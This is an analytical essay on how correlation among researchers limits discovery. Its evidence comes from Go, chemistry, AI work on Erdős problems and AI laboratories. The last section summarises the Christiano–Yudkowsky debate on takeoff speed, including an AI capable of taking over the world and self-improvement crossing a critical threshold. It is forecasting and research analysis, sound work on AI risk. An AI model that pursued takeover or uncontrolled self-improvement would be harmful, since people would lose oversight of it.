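A lucky field does about as well as a hundred independent researchers, and a fresh searcher has little chance of beating it. In an unlucky field, the fresh searcher's chance is about fifteen times what it would be against a hundred independent researchers. The average chance is 8.0%, higher than the 1/17, or 5.9%, we would get by treating the hundred researchers as 16 independent ones, because the unlucky fields raise the average by more than the lucky fields lower it.

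Records set in this way are also larger, because most of them occur when the previous best is low. They average 0.57 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 if the hundred researchers had been independent. Both averages are taken over a varying previous best, so they are higher than the excesses of 0.40 and 0.32 over fixed levels. Adding one searcher who does not share S raises the expected best by 0.045, about 18 times as much as adding another colleague who does.

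A funder would ideally send its fresh searchers to the unlucky fields, but a field's own results don't reveal its S.

### Are neglected directions worse?

So far, we have assumed that a fresh draw comes from the same distribution F as everyone else's. The most obvious objection is that researchers have good reasons for avoiding certain directions. If experienced people have judged a method unpromising, those who try it will be independent of the field but will mostly fail.

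A neglected direction can be the better choice even if its draws are less likely to succeed. Let α be the chance that a draw from it exceeds a high threshold, as a fraction of an ordinary draw's chance. By the weighted rule, a new searcher who takes this direction sets a record with probability α/(N_e + α). One who instead joins the existing field of n = 1,000 has a chance of 1 in 1,001, because the researchers there are interchangeable. With N_e = 100, the two chances are equal at α = N_e/n = 0.1, so the neglected direction is better whenever α is above 0.1.

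With an exponential tail, lowering every result by d multiplies its chance of passing a high bar by e^(−d/β), so an α of 0.1 corresponds to a disadvantage of 2.3β, which equals the shortfall. With a Pareto tail and a = 2, a neglected direction breaks even when its results are lower by a factor of 3.2, which also equals the shortfall. With normal draws, it breaks even when its results are about 0.7 standard deviations worse. A neglected direction therefore has a better chance of producing a record than one more conventional attempt if its disadvantage is smaller than the shortfall, and the more alike researchers are, the larger that disadvantage can be.

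Sourati and Evans (2023), in *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence*, tested whether ideas become less promising the further they are from what other scientists are likely to pursue. They used past papers and their authors to estimate which links between materials and properties scientists were likely to think of, such as links between a compound and the ability to turn heat into electricity, or between a drug and a disease. Their algorithm then proposed links that looked plausible from the literature, with a setting between −1 and 1 that made it favour or avoid those scientists were likely to think of.

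Most of the links that scientists were unlikely to reach had never been tested, so Sourati and Evans scored them with theoretical models, such as quantum-mechanical calculations for materials and maps of protein interactions for drugs. The chance that anyone would publish a link dropped sharply around a setting of zero, but average scores did not fall until nearly 0.4, and before that they rose above the average for published discoveries. If scientists already chose the best directions, the scores should have fallen as fast as the chance of publication. At the far extreme, where the algorithm ignored plausibility, the scores collapsed.

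This is good evidence against the claim that neglected directions are always worse, but the scores are predictions rather than experimental results, and suitable models existed for only about 45% of the properties. An average also doesn't show how often a direction produces exceptional results, which is what α measures. The algorithm chose neglected links that looked plausible, so the result doesn't apply to neglected links in general.

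*Science and Technology Advance through Surprise* (2019) finds that, among published work, surprising combinations of ideas tend to be unusually successful. Many untried combinations are nonsensical or bound to fail, so anyone who pursued them systematically would have a much lower success rate. The study suggests using the crowd's choices to identify where not to look, but a researcher would still have to choose among the remaining places.

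In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) try to solve that problem for research on language models. They identified 273 recurring ideas in 16,068 papers. They trained one model to score how coherent a combination of ideas was and another to score how likely any existing group of authors was to propose it. Choosing coherent combinations that existing groups were unlikely to propose gave more varied proposals than leading language models did, and human experts rated these proposals as highly on average as those from the best competing method.

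Using only data from before 2025, the method also found strictly new combinations that later appeared in 2025 papers, at 3.24 times the rate expected by chance. So some directions that looked unavailable were at least good enough for someone to publish soon afterwards. But the directions researchers reach within a year are probably the least neglected. Artiles and colleagues also report that choosing only for unavailability often produced less plausible directions, much as Sourati and Evans found at their extreme setting.

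Scientists may also avoid a direction for reasons unrelated to its quality. *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (2013) describes a tension between reliable productivity and risky innovation. It concludes that science benefits when individuals overcome their preference for established topics, but that not everyone should. This fits the calculation, because each fresh searcher raises N_e and makes the next one slightly less valuable.

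### Has copying already raised the bar?

The calculations also leave out the gains from copying in cumulative research. If copying has added g to the best result and the tail is exponential, a new searcher who starts from nothing has a chance of e^(−g/β)/(N_e + 1) of setting a record. Once g exceeds 2.3β, the searcher is less likely to set a record than in an independent field, where the chance is 1/(n + 1).

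A fresh searcher can also start from the best published result, since only the next step has to be independent. Suppose ten researchers all build on the latest best result, but their steps are so similar that they are equivalent to only three independent steps. Each round then adds 1.83β on average, instead of the 2.93β that ten independent steps would add. The shortfall grows by 1.1β every round, so correlation can reduce progress in cumulative research by more the longer it lasts. A fresh searcher who joins the ten and builds on the same result adds another β/4 per round, compared with β/11 in an independent group of ten.

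This reply is weaker if learning the latest result also means learning the assumptions behind it. Someone who spends five years mastering a field's methods may no longer be a fresh searcher. The reply also fails when the neglected direction can't use the field's results. A new approach may then need many steps before it matches the state of the art, let alone improves it, even if it could eventually achieve much better results.

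### Could the good ideas have run out?

If the number of ideas is limited, even a correlated field may eventually find the best one. Suppose a field chooses among K equally likely ideas, one of which is the best. If its choices are equivalent to N_e independent ones, the probability that it has found the best idea is 1 − (1 − 1/K)^N_e.

With 20 ideas and N_e = 100, this probability is 99.4%, so a fresh searcher has almost nothing left to find. With a thousand ideas, it is 9.5%, compared with 63% for a thousand independent researchers. A thousand fresh searchers would then raise it from 9.5% to 67%. The objection is therefore correct for problems with few ideas, but it requires N_e, and not just n, to be several times the number of ideas.

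There is some evidence that the supply of untried combinations grows as fields develop. In *Filling holes in science draws collective attention*, Luo and Evans (2026) mapped the concepts of 19 disciplines, placing concepts close together if papers often used them together. They looked for holes, empty regions between concepts, and counted a hole as filled if a paper combined the concepts needed to close it. Papers had filled 73.5% of the holes requiring two concepts, 8.1% of those requiring three and 0.2% of those requiring four.

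The number of four-concept holes grew roughly as the number of concepts to the power 1.87, so doubling the concepts in a discipline would multiply these holes by about 3.7. Luo and Evans estimated the number of holes in the six largest disciplines from this pattern because calculating it directly was too demanding.

But an unfilled hole isn't necessarily a missed discovery. The number of possible combinations rises quickly with the number of concepts, and most may be worthless. Papers that fill holes do receive more citations on average, and in fields such as psychology and geology this advantage is largest for four-concept holes. In mathematics and several other theoretical fields, it shrinks or disappears as the number of concepts rises. These figures cover only holes that somebody chose to fill, presumably because they looked promising, and citations measure attention more directly than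 quality.

Luo and Evans point out that the loss depends on whether smaller parts of a useful combination are also useful. Ordinary incremental research will probably find a combination of four ideas in time if it contains useful pairs and triples, but if the combination works only when all four are present, there are no partial successes to guide researchers to it. Their example is drug combinations, where some effects appear only when three or more drugs interact and can't be predicted from tests of pairs. Correlated researchers who all follow promising intermediate results would be most likely to miss such discoveries permanently.

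### When the answer is yes

For a batch of newcomers, most of these objections reduce to one inequality. Suppose m newcomers are worth m_e independent searchers, and each of those has a fraction α of an ordinary draw's chance of passing a high bar. They multiply the total effective number by 1 + αm_e/N_e, while the independent model predicts 1 + m/n. The field has therefore left more for them to find than that model predicts if

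α · (m_e/m) > N_e/n.

If newcomers can't build on a lead that the field gained by copying, that lead counts as a lower α. For the field of a thousand worth 100, the right-hand side is 0.1. If a thousand newcomers are worth 500 independent searchers and have half the usual chance, the left-hand side is 0.25. With an exponential tail, they would add β ln 3.5, or 1.25β, compared with the predicted 0.69β. If they are worth only 100, they need draws better than the field's own to exceed the prediction.

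The inequality applies to the total improvement from a batch, for any tail without a nearby ceiling. A single record can be expected to be larger than the independent model predicts only if the tail is also thinner than exponential, or if the field has had bad luck with something its members share.

We can learn little about α from a field's past results, because they include few attempts in the neglected directions. A small trial wouldn't settle its value either. If 300 independent newcomers with α = 1 joined a field worth 100 independent draws, they would fail to beat the field's best result 25% of the time. If the neglected directions were ten times worse (α = 0.1), the newcomers would fail 77% of the time, which is only about three times as often.

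## What happened when a different kind of searcher arrived?

In recent years, searchers with very different habits have entered a few long-established fields: programs in the board game Go, random choice in a chemistry laboratory, and AI systems in mathematics. If newcomers quickly find improvements that the old community missed, its members may have been searching in ways that were too similar. But the newcomers could also succeed because they are more able or try harder.

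The weighted rule for records shows why these explanations are hard to tell apart. Newcomers worth w ordinary draws take the lead over a field worth N_e with probability w/(N_e + w). The value of w depends on both how many independent attempts they make and how good those attempts are, so we can't infer from their success alone whether N_e was low or w was high. We would need a comparison that keeps ability and effort the same and changes only the method.

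### Go after AlphaGo

In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, and other programs stronger than any human followed in 2017. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, all from the first 60 moves of their games. For each position, the program KataGo chose its own move and estimated the chance of winning after that move and after the human's. The quality of the human move is 100% minus the difference between the two estimates.

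Quality changed little for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016. These estimates adjust for who was playing, so stronger players entering the profession can't explain the rise. But the adjustment could also hide earlier progress, if that progress came from each generation being better than the last.

Players also began to depart from earlier games sooner. In every game, some move produces a sequence that no earlier game in the record contains. This novel move tends to come later as the record grows, but after 2016 it suddenly came earlier. Before AlphaGo, novel moves were on average 0.61 percentage points worse than other moves, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards the gap was 0.09 points, because novel moves had improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60.

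Players might simply have memorised the programs' moves, so Shin and colleagues looked for improvements that copying could not explain:

- About 40% of human moves matched KataGo's choice. The other 60% improved in much the same way.
- Quality also rose between moves 21 and 50, although 99% of opening sequences are new by move 21 and players can hardly have memorised replies to them.
- Replies improved even when the opponent had just departed from KataGo's preferred line.
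- Novel moves that differed from KataGo's choice also began to come earlier.
- The trend in novelty hardly changed when they added 600,000 moves by a program to the record, dated just before AlphaGo's victory, so that copies of those moves no longer counted as new.

The last test is the weakest, since players may have studied many program moves missing from the added games. Together, though, the tests make it likely that players learned something they could use in unfamiliar positions.

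We would expect this if professionals had shared mistaken ideas about good play. They were able to play better moves, since they did so soon after the programs appeared, but that doesn't show they could have found those moves themselves. Before 2016, novel moves were usually worse than familiar ones, so players had a good reason to stick to moves from past games. A program that can check within seconds whether a new move is sound would have helped them even if they had not searched in similar ways.

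To isolate the effect of correlation, we could have similar groups of professionals study for the same time with two equally strong programs, one trained on human games and the other only on games against itself. If shared habits had held players back, the group that studied with the self-taught program should improve more. The novelty measure also compares players only with the past. If they all study with the same few programs, they could abandon their old habits together and still resemble one another.

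### Random experiments in chemistry

A random number generator has no skill, so if it does as well as experts, greater ability can't be the reason. Jia, Lynch and colleagues (2019), in *Anthropogenic biases in chemical reaction data hinder exploratory inorganic synthesis*, used one to study how chemists make crystals from metal oxides and amines, a class of organic molecules. The main database of crystal structures contained 5,010 such compounds, made with 415 amines. The 70 most popular amines, 17% of the total, appeared in 79% of the structures. The Gini coefficient was 0.654, where 0 means all amines are used equally often and values near 1 mean a few account for almost all use.

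Unpublished notebooks showed a similar pattern in the choice of reaction conditions. Three students had run 557 reactions over three years, almost all at pH 8, the value used in earlier published work.

Concentration alone doesn't prove that researchers are herding, because the popular choice may be the best one. Jia and colleagues mention that 36% of database entries in protein crystallography report using the additive polyethylene glycol, although its true success rate is 59%, so researchers may use this popular choice too little. *Standardizing Substrate Selection* reports that the ten most used reactions in medicinal chemistry all date from the last century, but allows that newer reactions may have chemical limitations.

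Jia and colleagues therefore tested whether the popular amines worked better. They chose 55 commercially available amines, of which 27 were popular and 28 were unpopular or absent from the database. Popular and unpopular amines did not differ significantly in cost. They planned ten reactions with each amine, choosing the pH and the amount of amine at random. At least one reaction produced a crystal of publishable quality for 17 of the 27 popular amines (63%) and for 21 of the other 28 (75%). The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26). An approximate 95% interval, computed from these counts, runs from a 12-point advantage for the popular amines to a 36-point advantage for the others. The neglected amines may be slightly worse but are unlikely to be much worse.

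Of the three cases, this one comes closest to isolating the effect of correlation. The same laboratory tried each amine about the same number of times and chose the conditions by the same random procedure, so neither ability nor effort explains the result. The result is good evidence that chemists avoided these amines for some reason other than a low success rate.

But a publishable crystal is an ordinary success, and the experiment doesn't show whether neglected amines produce exceptional materials as often as popular ones. The random conditions were also centred on the published ones, so the search stayed fairly close to what chemists had already tried. A fuller test would give experienced chemists and the random procedure the same number of reactions, then compare the best materials each found.

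The experiments also compared a computer model trained on 467 reactions that chemists had chosen with one trained on 370 random reactions. On 110 new reactions, the first model was right 69% of the time and the second 79%. The first correctly predicted only 46% of the successful reactions, compared with 85% for the second. This comparison somewhat favours the second model, because the new reactions were also random.

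In a further laboratory test, chemists tried reactions that one model predicted would succeed and the other predicted would fail. For two amines, each model predicted successes that the other did not. The model trained on human choices did slightly better, with 16 of its 20 reactions succeeding, compared with 12 of 20 for the model trained on random reactions. For six other amines, only the model trained on random reactions predicted successes that the other did not, and at least one of these reactions worked for each amine. Human choices may therefore be a reasonable guide to safe reactions but miss many others that work. *Yield Prediction of Organic Reactions in Biased Data Sets via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* calls the preference for familiar conditions a rational strategy for chemists who want a reaction to succeed. This strategy can still leave the field with too little variety, even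 if it is rational for each chemist.

### Mathematical problems that few people had tried

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester collects on a website. When the research organisation Epoch AI published *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the site listed 1,217 problems, 652 of them unsolved. Some are central to whole areas of mathematics, but many others never attracted much attention.

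An unsolved problem is evidence of correlated search only if many people have tried to solve it. If three mathematicians have each made one attempt, the problem has had few draws, even if their methods were very different. If an AI system then solves it, the most likely explanation is that the field had put little effort into it.

Some apparent discoveries turned out to be old solutions. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but it had only found solutions already in the literature. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that Bloom called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation". That Christmas, two young enthusiasts, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, believed they had solved Problem 333 with GPT-5.2. Within hours, another user of Bloom's website found that Erdős himself had published a solution in 1977.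 According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, their next solution, to Problem 728, had no known precedent.

A team led by Google DeepMind used AI to go through 700 problems that the website listed as open. It solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against treating 13 out of 700 as a success rate, since the figure mixes new proofs with literature searches and not all 700 problems were truly open. The survey also gives counts from a public register of AI work on Erdős problems. Of the contributions in which people played only a minor part, about half had no known comparable earlier work, about a fifth had comparable earlier work that was found only afterwards, and the rest built on work already known.

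A forgotten solution doesn't show correlated search either. Somebody had already made the successful draw, and later mathematicians didn't know about it.

In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) write that many of the problems AI had solved were obscure, and that their solutions were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. Those successes are useful, but they mostly show that neglected problems can be solved once somebody tries them. Bloom makes an exception for three famous problems, including the unit distance problem, that had been the subject of numerous papers.

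### A famous conjecture that was false

The unit distance problem is to find the maximum number of pairs among n points in a plane that can be exactly one unit apart. In 1946, Erdős conjectured that this maximum grows only slightly faster than n. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had found a counterexample using tools from algebraic number theory.

People may have missed it partly because they shared a belief. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), a collection of responses by mathematicians, says that perhaps most experts thought the conjecture was true. Mathematicians who believe a conjecture usually try to prove it, so a long record of failed proofs may include few serious attempts to find a counterexample.

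But according to the same source, the idea of using number fields was "not altogether new" and was hard to make work. Jacob Tsimerman, one of the mathematicians who commented, called the construction intimidating. This suggests technical ability mattered as well.

Once mathematicians had seen the approach, they improved the result within weeks, and four of them, including Bloom, used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture, on sums and products of real numbers. As in Go, experts could use the idea with the ability they already had, though they may have needed greater ability to find it.

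AI has helped to disprove other old conjectures. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) lists claimed disproofs of two conjectures, from 1979 and 1981, but presents the list as a record of claims, not a definitive count of solved problems. Disproofs don't necessarily point to shared beliefs among researchers, because AI systems may be unusually good at finding counterexamples.

Successes that companies choose to announce are weak evidence. When OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* in August 2026, it did not disclose how many other major problems it had tried without success, as eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* points out. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, makes the same complaint about most public evidence, which often omits the number of attempts, their cost and the amount of human help.

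### Sixty-eight problems with a fixed budget

Epoch AI's test avoids most of these difficulties. Bloom selected 68 conjectures that were unsolved in August 2026 and that he considered especially interesting and difficult. He estimated that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this standard. Each model made one attempt at each conjecture without human guidance, using at most $300 and 72 hours of working time. To succeed, it had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

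A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. A model may find a correct argument but fail to express it in Lean, so the test may underestimate the models' mathematical ability.

Epoch AI then gave Astra further attempts, often with larger budgets, and it solved three more. The table includes all its attempts, with descriptions of the arguments based on Bloom's first assessment.

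| Conjecture | Result | Successful attempts | Argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, on sets of numbers whose subsets all have different sums | disproved | 2 of 4 | linear algebra, essentially the same argument both times |
| 74, on infinite graphs that are nearly bipartite | disproved | 6 of 6 | elementary in the proof described, three distinct arguments |
| 126, on the prime factors of sums | proved | 4 of 4 | elementary and fairly short, three distinct arguments |
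| 548, on trees inside graphs | proved | 1 of 3 | surprisingly short |
| 571, on how many edges a graph can have without containing a given smaller graph | proved | 1 of 3 | the most difficult of the five |

The short proofs most strongly suggest that mathematicians' searches were correlated. Conjecture 548, the Erdős–Sós conjecture, dates from 1962, and mathematicians had proved many special cases. Astra's proof counts certain orderings of a graph's points in two ways, and the successful attempt took 20 hours and cost $363. Mathematicians had almost certainly spent at least that much effort on the problem, although an AI system can try far more ideas in 20 hours than a person can. Conjecture 126 has at least three different elementary proofs, so a large and varied group of researchers would have had several ways to find one. However, a proof may be very hard to discover even if it is easy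 to follow.

The other models' results suggest that Astra succeeded because of its ability, not just because it searches differently from humans. All five models differ from human mathematicians in broadly similar ways, so if that difference were enough, several of them should have succeeded. Astra solved conjectures 74 and 126 in all ten of its attempts, each for less than $300, while the other four models failed on both. Those models had only one attempt per conjecture, but luck is unlikely to explain all eight failures.

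Most of Astra's additional attempts failed. It made 172 attempts on 56 other conjectures, two to five on each, and solved none of them. In total, the attempts cost over $220,000 and produced five solutions. Being new to a field was therefore not enough to make progress on most of its hardest problems. Epoch AI described breakthroughs of this kind as "real but still fairly uncommon".

This assessment soon needed revision. In October, OpenAI released 722 papers that addressed 372 open problems, according to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026). The results page of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) shows that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures by 29 October, many of them through that release. Astra had solved five of the 17. It had repeatedly failed on all but seven of the conjectures it hadn't solved, so at least five of the other twelve solutions were to problems in that group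 of 56. Its failures therefore didn't mean that those problems were beyond the reach of any current method. The rapid change also shows that what one newcomer can find with a limited budget is an unreliable guide to what a field has overlooked.

### Separating method from ability in mathematics

AI systems may not follow a field's current fashions, but they are not fully independent of the mathematicians they compete with. Tao points out that they learn from the theories that mathematicians have built and refined over centuries.

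To isolate the effect of a field's habits, we could train two versions of the same model, one with the field's research papers and one without, and give them the same computing budget. We would first need to check that they were equally good at other mathematics. The First Proof project offers a suitable kind of test because it uses research problems whose solutions mathematicians have found but not yet published. For seven of the ten problems in its second round, at least one of four AI systems produced an acceptable solution. If the two versions did equally well on such problems, but the one without the field's papers solved famous conjectures that the other missed, the field's habits would be a better explanation than ability.

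Withholding papers from a model after training does not remove the methods it has already learned. Epoch AI gave its models an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers. Adamczewski and Bloom report that a similar collection made no difference to accuracy on another set of open conjectures, but models may already have learned the field's usual methods during training.

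## Does correlation among AI laboratories make sudden advances more likely?

If mathematicians can overlook short proofs for decades, AI laboratories may have overlooked large improvements to their own methods, even though they have far more money and are in a greater hurry. People who worry about AI risk have long disagreed about how likely such oversights are. A laboratory that made a large enough improvement alone might pull far ahead before anyone else could respond.

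### The argument from competition

*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) makes the best-known case for gradual progress. It argues that a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build than the thing itself, so we should expect somebody to build a slightly less capable AI before anybody builds an extremely capable one. The weaker system would already transform the economy. Competition makes this order more likely, because if a company could raise enough money to train a system capable of taking over the world, somebody could have raised half as much six months earlier and made enormous profits from a weaker one.

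MIRI, a research institute that studies risks from advanced AI, published a long exchange about this essay between Christiano and MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky (MIRI, 2021). Scott Alexander's summary of the dispute, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, presents Christiano as the successor to the economist Robin Hanson, who defended gradual progress against Yudkowsky in 2008.

In the exchange, Christiano expected big jumps mainly in fields where few people work. His best guess was that AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, had arrived about ten years ahead of the earlier trend in Go programs. He attributed this to how little anyone had invested in Go before DeepMind. He thought the industry would be spending perhaps trillions of dollars on research by the time AI systems became extremely powerful. Individual projects might still gain a lot from a single trick, he thought, but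 the leading ones would already have found the easy improvements.

Yudkowsky replied that an industry can spend a great deal in total and almost nothing on the approach that turns out to matter. Total spending on travelling machines far exceeded what the Wright brothers spent on their aeroplane, and companies were investing billions in better software when a small team built AlphaGo. Somebody might therefore spend a billion dollars on the decisive approach before anyone else has spent a hundred million. He accepted that AI might come to resemble chipmaking, where many competitors pursue small improvements in a direction they all agree on. But he did not think we should assume this, and he pointed out that even in chipmaking one company, TSMC, had a lead.

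He also argued that a small technical step can have large consequences. A nuclear chain reaction dies out if each neutron produces 0.999 new ones on average, but grows exponentially if each produces 1.001. Similarly, humans can build nuclear plants and chimpanzees can't, though the biological differences between them are fairly small. Christiano answered that evolution had not been selecting for the ability to build things, whereas engineers try to make AI as useful as possible, so its usefulness should rise more smoothly. He expected AI to take over AI research when it was about as fast as human researchers, with capabilities then doubling in a year, then six months, then three months and so on.

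The two had trouble finding a bet that would settle their disagreement. Both would forecast the next few years largely by extending existing trends, so several more years of steady progress would not refute Yudkowsky's view.

### What the effective number changes

Christiano's argument from competition works only if laboratories have tried many different approaches, not just made many attempts. Yudkowsky's reply about neglected approaches can be read as a claim that N_e is much smaller than the number of attempts, although neither uses the term.

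With an exponential tail and a constant N_e, a low effective number makes a fresh searcher more likely to set a record but doesn't change the record's expected margin. If a thousand researchers are worth only 100 independent draws, the chance that a fresh draw beats their best by at least 3β is about 1 in 2,000, compared with about 1 in 20,000 if all thousand were independent. Small improvements also become ten times more likely.

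A researcher who shares the field's habits still sets a record only about once in a thousand attempts. If all the laboratories stay alike, a low N_e therefore makes progress slower, not more sudden. The improvements they miss remain available to an outsider or to a laboratory that changes how it searches.

Similar laboratories also tend to have similar results. If ten laboratories draw their results independently from the same normal distribution, the best leads the second best by 0.54 standard deviations on average. With a correlation of 0.8 between laboratories, the average lead falls to 0.24, because the component they all share doesn't affect the difference between them. Similar results among the leading companies are therefore poor evidence that little remains to be discovered.

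Adding independent competitors doesn't always shrink the leader's margin. If the draws have an exponential tail with scale β, the best is ahead of the second best by β on average, whether there are ten draws or ten thousand. With more competitors, a given laboratory is less likely to make the next breakthrough, but if it does, the breakthrough need not be smaller.

Yudkowsky's argument about consequences does not depend on N_e, which affects how good the best method is likely to be but not what happens when somebody uses it. If AI systems can improve themselves and this process has a critical point, as a chain reaction does, an ordinary small improvement could cross it even if every laboratory searched independently.

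### How alike are the laboratories?

Most leading language models use versions of the transformer, a neural-network design that eight Google researchers published in 2017. All eight had left Google by 2023, several to found AI companies. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. When researchers change companies, they bring their habits and opinions about what works, even if they reveal no secrets.

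Laboratories also copy one another's designs directly. In the technical report for its model Kimi K2 (2025), the Chinese company Moonshot AI describes an architecture similar to that of DeepSeek-V3, a rival's model. Shared tests can also make research more alike by rewarding the same improvements everywhere. For example, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) measures progress partly with public benchmarks, including one from the evaluation organisation METR that is used to test many developers' models.

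Reasoning models show how quickly a method can spread among laboratories. In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. OpenAI did not publish the details of its method, but rivals produced comparable systems in about four months. Google released an experimental reasoning model in December, and on 20 January 2025 DeepSeek and Moonshot each released one, with reports describing their methods.

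Both Chinese companies reported that a fairly simple form of reinforcement learning worked without an elaborate search through possible solutions or a separate model to score each step. This looks like one of Merton's multiples, though the two discoveries were not fully independent, because both teams could see from o1 that training a model to reason at length was worth trying. That may have been the hardest thing to find out.

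These examples are good evidence that laboratories quickly become alike after a success. They are weaker evidence of how similar the laboratories' unsuccessful or unpublished work is, which also affects N_e. Secrecy may keep the search varied, since companies can't copy experiments they don't know about, but it also lets several of them repeat the same failure.

Secrecy also makes the correlation hard to measure from outside. *When AI Builds AI*, published by Georgetown University's research centre CSET, reports that evidence about the automation of AI research comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary releases by companies. Outsiders can compare finished models but can't count how many laboratories rejected the same idea for the same reason.

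### The scaling rule that laboratories followed

In at least one case, several laboratories made the same expensive mistake. A laboratory with a fixed amount of computing power has to decide how large a model to train and how much text to use. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020), from OpenAI, recommended spending most of any increase in computing power on a larger model. Under its rule, a laboratory with ten times the computing power would train a model about five and a half times as large on only 1.8 times as much text.

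OpenAI's GPT-3, released that year, had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Over the next two years, other laboratories built larger models without using more text:

| Model | Laboratory | Parameters (billions) | Training text (billions of tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | OpenAI | 175 | 300 |
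| Jurassic-1 (2021) | AI21 Labs | 178 | 300 |
| Gopher (2021) | DeepMind | 280 | 300 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG (2021) | Microsoft and Nvidia | 530 | 270 |
| Chinchilla (2022) | DeepMind | 70 | 1,400 |

The last row shows the correction. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models and concluded that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion. They tested this with Chinchilla, which used about as much computing power as Gopher but had a quarter of the parameters and nearly five times the text. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, and Gopher scored 60%.

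According to the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to their results, a model with Chinchilla's proportions would have predicted text as well as Gopher with about 30% of Gopher's computing power. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) found errors in that fit, and its corrected values raise the figure to about 50%. The new proportions therefore made training an estimated two to three and a half times as efficient at this scale.

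*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computing power needed for a given performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, the correction was worth 8 to 14 months of ordinary progress. This is a noticeable jump from a single paper, but small compared with the ten years Christiano estimated for AlphaZero. It was not sudden enough to put DeepMind out of reach. DeepMind published the method, and in February 2023 Meta released a 65-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

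The case supports both sides. Several well-funded competitors overlooked a large and fairly simple improvement for about two years, as we would expect if they were searching in similar ways. But DeepMind, which had made the same mistake with Gopher, corrected it without help from an outsider. We know about this mistake only because somebody corrected it, so a history like this one would not include any larger mistake that all the laboratories still share.

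### Thirty thousand automated researchers

AI systems can now do part of the searching. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that about 30,000 agents were running at once on its main internal research platform. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, such as writing code and running an experiment.

Suppose that each agent makes one draw from a normal distribution and that any two draws have an illustrative correlation of 0.8. The agents would then be equivalent to about 19 independent draws, while the rough formula n^(1−ρ) gives 8. The table gives results for other arrangements, all computed by matching the expected best draw.

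| Agents | Correlation | Effective number of draws |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 0.8 between all pairs | 19 |
| 60,000 | 0.8 between all pairs | 22 |
| 30,000 | 0.5 between all pairs | about 330 |
| 30,000 in ten equal groups | 0.8 within groups, 0.5 between them | about 90 |
| 30,000 in ten equal groups | 0.8 within groups, none between them | about 420 |

Doubling the number of agents adds only three effective draws. Dividing the original 30,000 into ten groups that differ moderately adds about 70.

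The real number of draws could be well below 30,000, because many agents may be working on parts of the same project or doing routine engineering. It could also be much higher over a year, as agents finish one task and start another. N_e measures variety rather than speed, so even very similar agents may speed up research a great deal if each step builds on the last.

The easiest way to lower the correlation is to change the prompt. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, asked language models for several answers together with their probabilities, and got 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity in creative writing as from asking directly. But a prompt mainly changes which ideas an agent considers. If the model has learned that a method doesn't work, agents with different prompts may all reject it.

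Experimental results or different training data could change those beliefs. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025), which uses language models to improve computer programs, runs and scores each new program, so it can keep a surprising idea that works. It also keeps separate populations of programs, which slows the spread of any one solution. If all agents saw the same ranking and built on the top-ranked solution, they could converge as Derex and Boyd's fully connected groups did. Using models from different companies should also help, but less than the number of models suggests, because they often make similar mistakes.

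The 2026 studies by Gençay and by Artiles and colleagues suggest that variety also depends on which model proposes the ideas and how those ideas are selected. Neither study measured how often agents' best results coincide, so we can't use them to choose between the rows of the table.

### What copying and computing power change

If rivals reproduce a new method within four months, as they did with reasoning models, even a large discovery gives the laboratory that made it only a short lead. The field as a whole may still advance suddenly, because everyone adopts the improvement at almost the same time. Copying can also delay discoveries by making laboratories more alike.

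AI may speed up this copying. Anthropic reports that on CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can rerun a published paper's code and confirm its results, the success rate rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. This skill is less useful for copying a rival's secret method, because the test supplies code and data that the copier would lack. A short lead could also become more valuable if progress accelerates. A four-month lead is a third of a doubling when capabilities double every year, but more than a full doubling when they double every three months, as in the later part of Christiano's scenario.

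Some improvements may depend more on computing power than on how researchers search. In Open Philanthropy's model of AI progress, 2020 algorithms would have been enough for AI that can do nearly all cognitive work, given enough computing power. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* explains that capabilities in this model rise continuously with computing power and with work on algorithms. If that is right, overlooking a better algorithm mostly delays progress, because more computing power can make up for it. But the model assumes this continuity, so it isn't evidence against Yudkowsky's thresholds.

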